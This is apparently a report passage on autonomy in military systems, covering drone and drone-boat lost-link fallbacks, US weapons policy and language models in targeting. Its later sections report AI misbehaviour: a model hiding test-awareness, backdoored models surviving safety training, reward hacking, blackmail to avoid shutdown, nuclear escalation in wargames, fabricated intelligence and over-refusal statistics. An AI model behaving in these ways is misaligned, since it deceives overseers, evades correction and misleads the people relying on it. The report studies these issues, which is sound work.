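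### Six responses to a lost link

A mine's fallback starts on a timer, but a drone or boat must first detect that it has lost contact. Radio links often fade and return, so if the computer waits only a second before treating the link as lost, a hill that briefly blocks the signal can end the mission. A longer wait leaves the vehicle unsupervised for longer. In one minute, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres.

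After that wait, the designers have six main options:

| Default | Harm it prevents | What it costs | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Collisions by a moving vehicle that nobody controls | The mission; the vehicle becomes an obstacle and an easy target | Slow vehicles and boats in a cleared test area |
| Return | A crash or capture far from base | The mission; an enemy can predict the route | Surveillance flights with reliable navigation |
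| Loiter | Abandoning a mission over a brief interruption | Fuel, and more time exposed to enemy fire | Short gaps in contact, away from air defences |
| Self-destruct | Capture, or explosives left behind | The vehicle, and possible injuries from the blast or debris | Mines, or secret equipment over empty ground |
| Continue the assigned attack | The target's escape, and any harm it would then do | The chance to call off the attack | The last seconds before hitting a clearly military target |
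| Choose a new target | Mission failure when jamming lasts or the first target has gone | False engagements that nobody can stop | At most, areas where almost every object is a military target |

Designers can use these options in sequence. A drone might loiter for five minutes, fly home if contact has not returned, and come down in an empty area if it cannot get home. Each step uses up resources that the next one needs. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes at 30 metres per second can reach a base 36 kilometres away, but after loitering for five minutes it can reach only 27 kilometres.

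*System Considerations*, a page of US Navy guidance, requires uncrewed aircraft to have an automatic means of recovery after a lost link, so that their behaviour stays predictable. It also mentions an independent system for ending the flight, which an operator can trigger by hand if the aircraft has no redundancy. Predictable behaviour helps air traffic controllers move other aircraft out of the way, but it also helps an enemy work out where the drone will go next.

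### Boats that stopped in the water

More than a dozen drone boats failed during a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The boats, which used software from the American weapons company Anduril, rejected their commands and idled as a fail-safe, which left them motionless in the water. Sailors warned of safety violations and potential loss of life.

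Anduril replied that its difficulties were typical of weapons development. The Journal had also reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. The reply is reasonable for the boats, since tests are meant to find faults before equipment is used in war, but less persuasive for the Altius, which Ukraine was already using in combat.

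Stopping met the test's basic safety aim and put the boat in a safe state in the railway sense, because a motionless boat cannot run anyone down. But moving vessels still have to avoid it. Reuters reported that in a separate Navy test that July, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water.

In combat, a stationary boat is easier to hit or capture, and a crew sent to recover it would be in danger. If the boats were protecting a ship, stopping would leave it exposed, like an air-defence battery that shuts down during a raid. An enemy who knew that the boats stopped when they received unusable commands would have a strong reason to interfere with those commands.

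The failure of so many boats at once almost certainly had a common cause, such as shared software. If each boat in a group of 30 had an independent 5 per cent chance of going idle, one or two would usually do so, and more than a dozen would stop together less than once in a billion exercises. Adding more boats of the same type would not protect the fleet against a shared fault.

### The drone that came down in Iran

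Returning home keeps a vehicle from drifting, but it works only if the vehicle can locate home. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy US surveillance drone. The United States acknowledged losing the aircraft, and Barack Obama said his government had asked for it back. The cause of the loss is disputed.

Iranian sources first reported that Iranian forces had shot the drone down, and later credited electronic warfare. An Iranian engineer then told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's communications and fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its own base. US officials blamed a malfunction. No public evidence establishes which account is correct, and Iran had an obvious interest in claiming a technical success.

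The engineer's account is possible in principle. In a 2012 demonstration, researchers from the University of Texas misled a small civilian drone with false satellite-navigation signals. But civilian signals are unencrypted and military ones are much harder to imitate, so the demonstration does not show that Iran did the same to an RQ-170.

The weakness exists whether or not Iran used it. An enemy who can cut the link can trigger a drone's return, and one who can also corrupt its navigation may influence where the drone ends up. The return default was designed for accidental loss of contact, when the navigation system usually still works.

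As with Auto GCAS, independent sensors reduce this danger, but the drone still needs a fallback for when they disagree. Self-destruction would prevent capture, but it would also destroy drones that would have returned safely. If 90 of every 100 drones that lose contact would return safely and an enemy would capture the other ten, destroying all 100 would sacrifice 90 aircraft to prevent ten captures. This is worthwhile only if the secrets in one captured drone are worth more than nine aircraft.

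### Finishing the attack in Ukraine

Stopping or returning isn't much use to a small attack drone that meets jamming on almost every flight. Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Most are cheap drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link, and so can hills or the horizon when the drone descends towards its target.

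Terminal guidance lets the drone cover the last part of the flight alone:

1. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the video screen.
2. A program on the drone follows the selected object from one image to the next.
3. The program steers to keep the object in the centre of its view.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the same object.

The Bumblebee, a drone that Ukraine uses, can complete an attack in this way once a person has selected the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

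AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, according to a March 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cited by Steckler. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $300. If a $500 drone has a 15 per cent chance of arriving, each arrival costs about $3,300. If adding a module raises the price to $800 and the chance to 75 per cent, each arrival costs about $1,070.

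A drone can reach its target and still miss, and Steckler notes that the precision of these strikes remains low. Transformer reports that the drones are less accurate than skilled pilots. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80 per cent of the drones that arrive under a pilot's control hit the selected target, but only 50 per cent of those that arrive under automatic guidance do.

| Per 100 drones | Arrive | Hit the selected target | Hit something else |
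|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's control throughout | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Automatic guidance at the end | 75 | 37–38 | 37–38 |

The module triples hits, but it also increases strikes on things other than the target about twelvefold. In an empty field most of the additional misses would only make craters, but in a town they could kill people, so the module might be a good trade in one place and a bad one a few kilometres away.

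The time without a link also matters. A drone 500 metres from its target at 20 metres per second flies alone for 25 seconds. Suppose that something happens on average once every ten minutes that would make a pilot call off an attack, such as a civilian car stopping beside the target. The chance that this happens within T seconds is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−T/600)

The figure is about 4 per cent for 25 seconds, 39 per cent for five minutes and 95 per cent for half an hour. Continuing an assigned attack by default is therefore much easier to defend if the weapon lost contact in the last few seconds of the attack than if it lost contact half an hour earlier.

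Several writers and officials argue that armed forces now need autonomy to fight at all. In the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) tells the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. He suggests that autonomous systems could keep track of targets after losing contact, but warns that the technology is advancing faster than testing and training. Several technology and defence companies supported the report, although the council says it retains independent control over the content and conclusions of its work. US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the same article, a Pentagon official says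 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The evidence from Ukraine shows a large benefit from letting a drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen, but it reveals little about letting a drone choose its next target. Steckler reports that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one human pilot. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. A growing number of drones avoid jamming without relying on onboard guidance by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The cable adds weight and limits how far the drone can fly, but it lets the pilot call off the attack until the end.

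### The American clause on lost communications

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and engaging new targets on their own if communications were degraded or lost. Semi-autonomous weapons are those that engage only targets an operator has selected.

The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that clause, but it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets an operator has chosen. The 2012 version required a time limit on engagements, and the current one adds a limit on their area. A weapon that cannot stay within what its operator intended must end the engagement or obtain further input. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, concludes in *DoD Autonomous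 Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

| Default | Under the 2012 clause | Under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, return or self-destruct | Allowed, since the weapon selects no target | Allowed |
| Loiter | Allowed | Allowed, but a later attack must fit the intended time and area |
| Continue the assigned attack | Allowed, since an operator selected the target | Still semi-autonomous, within the same limits |
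| Choose a new target | Forbidden for a semi-autonomous weapon | Makes the weapon autonomous, which generally means senior review |

In a case between the last two rows, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon may then attack vehicles within it. Selecting a type of tank does not count as selecting a specific group, because the weapon could then attack any tank of that type it found.

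Dropping the clause probably changed less than it seems to. Under the old policy too, a drone that picked new targets when its link failed did not count as semi-autonomous, and its developers could seek approval for it as an autonomous weapon. But the old clause specified what engineers had to prevent after a failure, while the current definition describes what a weapon is intended to do. Suppose a drone's tracking program loses a tank in smoke and locks on to a lorry. The drone then attacks something that nobody selected, which its designers never intended. In the 2023 text, preventing this is part of a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

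Under the directive, this duty does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so the policy accepts a trade between safety and performance. Neither version covers every harm from a lost link, because a boat can block a shipping lane or a drone can land in enemy territory without selecting a target. The 2023 directive also excludes mines. The policy may change again, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

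### Faults that arrive together

A fallback can pass every test that involves a single fault and still fail in use, because it relies on other parts of the vehicle that may also have failed. Returning requires navigation, loitering requires fuel, and terminal guidance requires a clear view. The electrical failure in the South Korean F-16 disabled a safeguard and the pilot's instruments together, and an enemy can try to cause similar combined failures deliberately.

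Suppose a drone's radio and its satellite navigation each fail on 1 flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both occur on 1 flight in 10,000, so there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the combination will occur during 1,000 test flights. An enemy who jams both can cause the double failure on every flight over the front line.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Imagine a drone with the following conditions:

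- a radio link that is working, intermittent or lost
- satellite navigation that is working, lost or false
- a camera that is clear or obscured
- a battery that is full or low

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. With five phases of flight, from launch to landing, there are 180 situations to check. Testing normal operation and each fault separately covers only 35 of them.

The order of events matters too. If a drone loses its link, starts home and then regains the link, its designers must have decided whether it should resume an attack that its pilot ordered ten minutes earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires software tests after changes to identify any new operating states (descriptions of the system's condition). Officials can order tests of each new state, and changes to how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

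If engineers write the fallback as explicit rules, a program can check all 180 situations and every change between them. It could prove, for example, that the drone never enters attack mode unless an operator has selected the target. This is much easier than verifying an image classifier, because the conditions are few and exactly defined.

The proof still assumes that the drone correctly identifies its situation. False navigation signals may look normal, and a forged command can make a hijacked link appear healthy, so the lost-link fallback never starts. Testers therefore need a red team to attempt these deceptions, as well as a list of parts to switch off.

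Learned components can make the fallback itself less reliable. A drone that cannot rely on satellite signals may navigate home by matching camera images to a map. Steckler writes that such methods work best for aircraft at high altitude, where satellite pictures are a good reference, and work less well in poor visibility. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may perform worse in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical landscapes. A return-home function that worked on every test flight in one country may therefore need retesting before the drone flies in another.

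## Language models in intelligence and targeting

When armed forces use language models in targeting, a person normally stands between the model and the weapon, and commanders treat that person as the main safeguard, whereas a drone that has lost its radio link may attack when nobody can stop it. A language model is a learned component trained on huge amounts of text, and it produces its answer a few letters or words at a time. Unlike a target recogniser, which picks a label from a fixed list, it can summarise a hundred reports or draft a plan of attack, so its mistakes can take almost any form.

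### What Claude did in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, which the US military called Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built from the earlier drone-video project. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command now uses the system.

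According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision programs mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, and a user can select one, compare the weapons within reach and order the strike on the same screen. Staff could also ask Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, questions in ordinary English, or have it summarise documents or look for patterns in thousands of detections.

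Published accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites a source who said that Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people ran the targeting process. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude helps to identify points of interest but "does not directly create targets". Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes a larger role, with Claude ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike.

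Accounts also differ on the number of targets. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds, with coordinates and an order of priority. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post but says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000. The paper seems to have confused the number of targets suggested with the number that US forces struck in the first 24 hours. Some of the confusion also comes from treating Claude and Maven as one system. A vision program may find a vehicle, and an old database may supply a building's coordinates, before Claude processes any text about either.

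Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. According to Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Maven supported strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days, and use of its language models peaked at about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. The Pentagon released no figures on what staff used Maven for, and it declined to give examples from the war. It also has not published how often staff rejected or corrected a suggestion, which would be the best evidence of whether they were really making the decisions.

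The main appeal of language models in targeting is speed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No independent measurement supports the figure. The Pentagon has ordered Claude's removal from Maven in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use, but other companies' models are likely to take over the work.

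### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). About 120 of the dead were children. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by late October 2026, so what follows rests on satellite images and on officials who spoke anonymously:

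1. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Between 2013 and 2016 a wall went up between the two, and the school later had its own website.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
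3. Central Command took the site's details from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, as Time (2026) relates from the preliminary findings.
4. Maven helped staff to compress target reviews that had once taken hours into minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

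A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that even those who knew about it were at first confused about why the building was on the target list (article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

No public evidence shows that Claude or any other AI model chose the school. CBS News could not verify whether the strike involved Claude. EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. If it did, the software may only have passed on an entry that people had made years before. Former officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans and their outdated data.

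The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg said AI played a part in the failure because some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

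CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account. They said the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if some officers skipped the warnings and others later in the process assumed that a target without a warning had been checked.

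An alert that a user can dismiss is a weak safeguard, because the process continues unless somebody acts. A fail-safe version would remove any target with an overdue record from the strike list until an analyst had looked at a recent image. If 300 of 1,000 targets were overdue and each took half an hour to check, the first day's list would need another 150 hours of work. Delaying a strike on a building that had stood in the same place for years would probably have made little difference.

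Palantir has since added tools that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies, but did not say how many.

### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported on 18 September that the intelligence report was wrong and that an analyst had written it with AI (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026).

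Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which other officials treated like any other.

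Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that it misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions.

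The first error was an ordinary one for a language model, which can produce fluent but unsupported statements. The second use of AI did more damage because it presented a guess in the format readers associate with checked intelligence. Labeling the conclusion as a chatbot's might have prompted somebody to read the manifest days earlier.

Officials could also call off the operation after it had begun, as they could with SAC's bombers under positive control. But they caught the error late, and may have been lucky to catch it. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

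### Human review and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, as the analyst in Hawaii did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. If the Bloomberg account is right, Minab was partly an error of omission. Such errors are harder to guard against because there is no wrong statement on the screen to question.

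Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent also affected how much participants relied on it.

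This suggests that a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving people from mild distrust to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, not trained analysts reading intelligence reports. An analyst has more knowledge to draw on, but a well-written paragraph gives fewer clues that it is wrong than a blurred photograph does.

Speed and volume add to the problem. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, which according to CSIS was ten times as many as they could have struck before Maven. The Army corps that used Maven in artillery exercises ran its targeting cell with about 20 people. If 20 people each spent 12 hours doing nothing but checking 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Central Command probably had more staff, but they also had other work to do.

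The expected number of strikes on wrongly identified sites is

W = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of targets, e is the share with a serious error in their records and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Nobody has published e or c for the Iran campaign, so the figures here are invented:

| Situation | Targets per day | Records with a serious error | Errors caught | Wrong strikes per day |
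|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow review | 100 | 1% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Ten times the targets, same care | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| Ten times the targets, hurried review | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| Hurried review, better records | 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1 |

Even if reviewers remain just as careful, ten times as many targets means ten times as many wrong strikes. If the faster pace also makes them careless, the number rises fiftyfold. The last row supports using more AI. Software that compared every target with recent images and public maps might remove enough errors to make up for the faster pace, and NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for something similar.

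Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants people and machines to check each other. Like the two strong links in a nuclear weapon, these checks help most if they fail independently. A person who looks only at what the machine flags is not an independent check. To make the review more independent, a headquarters could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's answer, or add known errors to the software's list to see how many the reviewers find. Both methods use time the software was meant to save. Witnesses at a September 2026 hearing warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

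### When a model declines to answer

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a bomb. These refusals are a safeguard for a civilian company, but for a soldier asking how to clear a booby-trapped building, a refusal is a defect and a kind of missed engagement.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), EdgeRunner AI, which develops language models for military use, measured how often models refuse questions that a soldier might legitimately ask. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the questions, and the company tested 31 public models on them. The worst model refused 98.2 per cent of the questions. The company then altered a military version of an open model to suppress its refusals. This raised the share of questions the model answered by 66.5 percentage points and reduced its performance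 on other military tasks by about 2 per cent.

The company has an interest in the result. Its chief executive argues that armed forces should buy small models built for military work, "including systems developed by companies such as his own", according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. The 98.2 per cent is also the highest rate rather than a typical one. More importantly, testing with legitimate questions can reveal only needless refusals. A buyer would also need to test requests that a model ought to refuse, such as a plan to attack a hospital, to find out how many useful refusals are lost along with the needless ones.

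Companies that sell general-purpose models have their own reason to keep refusals in place, since most of their customers are civilians. Adapting the models to military work is also technically difficult, because developers usually train them to be honest and harmless, while that work can require secrecy, deceiving an enemy and lawfully using force. The think tank CNAS points out that a military model has to do these things when authorised and not otherwise, which is harder to train than a general rule.

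A refusal of this sort did not decide what happened at Minab or with the Chinese ship. The chatbot in Hawaii would have done better to abstain by saying that the manifest did not show what the cargo was. Language models have often been bad at abstaining. Kane and Chaudhry report that on HalluLens, a set of tests from 2025, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions and invented answers to up to 94 per cent of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models invent answers less often, but their remaining errors may be harder to catch, because users who rarely see errors stop looking for them.

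### What is lost when a model may only advise

Organisations can also limit what a model can access and do. CNAS describes the usual arrangement, in which a model that analyses intelligence can access only some of the data, one that helps plan operations cannot carry them out, and one that supports cyber operations runs in a sealed environment under human supervision.

Each limit reduces performance, and the loss grows as models improve. An analyst's assistant would find more with access to more databases, and a planning model would be faster if it could send orders directly. CNAS expects this loss to increase pressure to relax the limits. It also expects that how much armed forces can use a model will depend more on confidence in its behaviour than on its ability.

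The performance lost to an advice-only rule depends on the target. If an officer needs ten minutes to approve a strike, a mobile missile launcher may have driven away, but a headquarters building will still be there. Commanders could therefore insist on slow approval for fixed sites and lose very little. The rule also gives less protection than it seems to. The chatbot in Hawaii had no authority, but its advice still led to aircraft being launched because each person who passed it on treated it as somebody else's finding.

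Limits on data access can cause errors. The analyst's note about Minab did not help because it was stored in a system that the targeting database could not reach. It might be safer to let software read widely, so that it can find contradictions, but strictly limit what it can send or change. However, a model with such wide access can also leak more if an enemy compromises it.

### Wargames in which models escalated

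Some officials want language models to help with larger questions, such as how to respond to an invasion. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations of eight fictional countries, with copies of a single model running all eight in each simulation. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training all escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. That last version was the most violent, which suggests that safety training helps.

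In a test of newer models published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing.

To compare language models with people, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses. Players who know that a war is imaginary may take risks that real leaders would not, and models learn from much fiction and strategic theory in which crises go badly.

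In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Panter and a colleague object that these studies use off-the-shelf models without any of the adjustments a responsible military would make. In a counter-study, the two found that simply telling a model to "be cautious" or to "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced escalation. They argue that purpose-built systems could do much better.

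The essay is right that the early results do not predict how a carefully configured system would behave. But if a few words in a prompt can make a model less aggressive, different wording can presumably make it more aggressive, and commanders under attack are likely to ask for ways to win. The essay gives no figures for how well the cautious prompts worked under such pressure.

Models also differ in how readily they recommend escalation. CSIS researchers tested seven models on 400 expert-written crisis scenarios and found that Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and such rankings go out of date within months. None of the wargames tested the job Claude reportedly had in Iran, which was mostly to process reports. They provide evidence about the advice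 models give leaders, but little about the risk of a mistaken target.

### Why testing is harder here

A language model's summaries are harder to test than a recogniser's answers. A tester can show a recogniser 30,000 civilian vehicles and mark each answer right or wrong, but a summary of 200 intelligence reports has no single correct version. Every sentence may be accurate even though the summary omits the most important fact, and only someone who knows the reports well can tell.

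Checking a model's answer against its sources would not have been enough at Minab. A faithful summary of the targeting database would have described the site as a military facility, and a test of faithfulness would have given that summary full marks even though the site was a school. Testers would need to include cases in which the records are wrong and measure how often the model finds evidence that contradicts them.

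Few such tests exist. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, the number of studies that benchmark language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 per cent concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks or biological threats. CSIS proposes judging a model the way one would judge a junior staff officer, by how well it interprets a commander's intent when the situation is unclear. It also recommends "uplift" studies, in which staff do the same task with and without AI. For Maven, such a study could compare how many wrong targets get through as well as how long the work takes.

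Some models also respond differently when a scenario looks like a test. CNAS reports that, more than 80 per cent of the time in some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced text indicating that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often.

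Both models date from 2025, but a later model had the same problem. In early 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results about how the model would behave in use. If a later model mentioned tests less often, that would not show that it recognised fewer of them, because it may recognise tests without writing so.

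Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of real cases, never misbehaves in tests that it recognises, and recognises a share w of them. Testers will then see it misbehave at a rate of

(1 − w) × m

If m is 1 per cent and w is 10 per cent, the observed rate will be 0.9 per cent, which is close to the truth. If w is 80 per cent, it will be 0.2 per cent. The same effect weakens the rule of three. Of 30,000 trials without a failure, 24,000 may have been trials in which the model would have behaved well anyway. The other 6,000 rule out only failure rates above 1 in 2,000, not 1 in 10,000. Realistic tests help, but building one for military use requires secret data and an expert.

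### Why a more capable model can be worse

Most of the systems in the earlier cases make fewer mistakes as they become more capable. CNAS argues that this may not be true of a misaligned model, which pursues an objective its operators did not intend.

Training can teach a system to do something its designers didn't intend, without anybody noticing. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects by rewarding it when people watching through a camera approved. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. In another, a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still went to the right.

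A targeting system could make the same kind of error if it learned to look for buildings inside the boundaries of old military compounds instead of buildings in military use. If a region had 100 such buildings and ten were now schools or clinics, a weak version that found 30 of the 100 would put about three civilian buildings on the target list. A stronger version that found 90 would put about nine on it, and might describe each one more persuasively. If the system had learned the right objective, the stronger version would have found more military sites and fewer civilian ones.

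CNAS adds that errors are less likely to cancel out when a system has the wrong objective, because it pursues that objective consistently. A capable model may also hide what it is doing. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then to cause harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the behaviour.

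The evidence that such problems will appear in military use is mixed. Much of it comes from contrived experiments, such as one in which models could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and CNAS accepts that models have so far behaved less severely in real use. Some later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were both more capable and better behaved than earlier ones. But war produces the unfamiliar situations in which a wrongly learned objective is most likely to show, and an enemy will try to create more of them.

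Testers can sometimes spot misalignment in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. CNAS warns buyers not to penalise models simply because this text contains signs of deception. Developers could respond by training away the signs but not the deceptive behaviour, and buyers would lose one of the few ways to detect it.

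## United States policy on testing before fielding

In the US military, a named official decides whether soldiers may use a system and formally accepts the remaining risk, even when testers cannot measure how often the system will fail. The rules for this decision were written mainly for hardware and conventional software. Since 2025, the Pentagon's leaders have also pressed for faster fielding.

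### How a programme accepts risk

The main rulebook is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A programme first lists its hazards and gives each one a severity and a probability. The most severe category, catastrophic, covers any death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Negligible, the mildest, covers injuries that cost no working days and losses below $100,000. The two ratings together give a risk level:

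| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. The standard prefers measured rates, but where there are none it allows verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for a remote hazard.

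The programme then tries to reduce each risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, so the standard explicitly allows a trade between safety and performance. It ranks removing the hazard through design as the best remedy, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safeguards, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An order telling analysts to check every target is a procedure, so it ranks last, below engineered safeguards such as a strong link in a nuclear weapon.

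Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an official must accept any remaining risk before it exposes people, equipment or the environment. The top acquisition official of the service or the department accepts high risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the users must agree before a serious or high risk is accepted.

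### A targeting aid without a probability

A machine-learning program might mark missile launchers in drone images, with an analyst approving each strike. If it mistakes a bus for a launcher and the analyst approves the strike, people may die, so the severity is catastrophic. The severity category is the same whether the strike kills one driver or everyone in a crowded school.

The probability then determines who signs:

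| Estimated probability of a wrongful death | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | Top acquisition official |
| Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |

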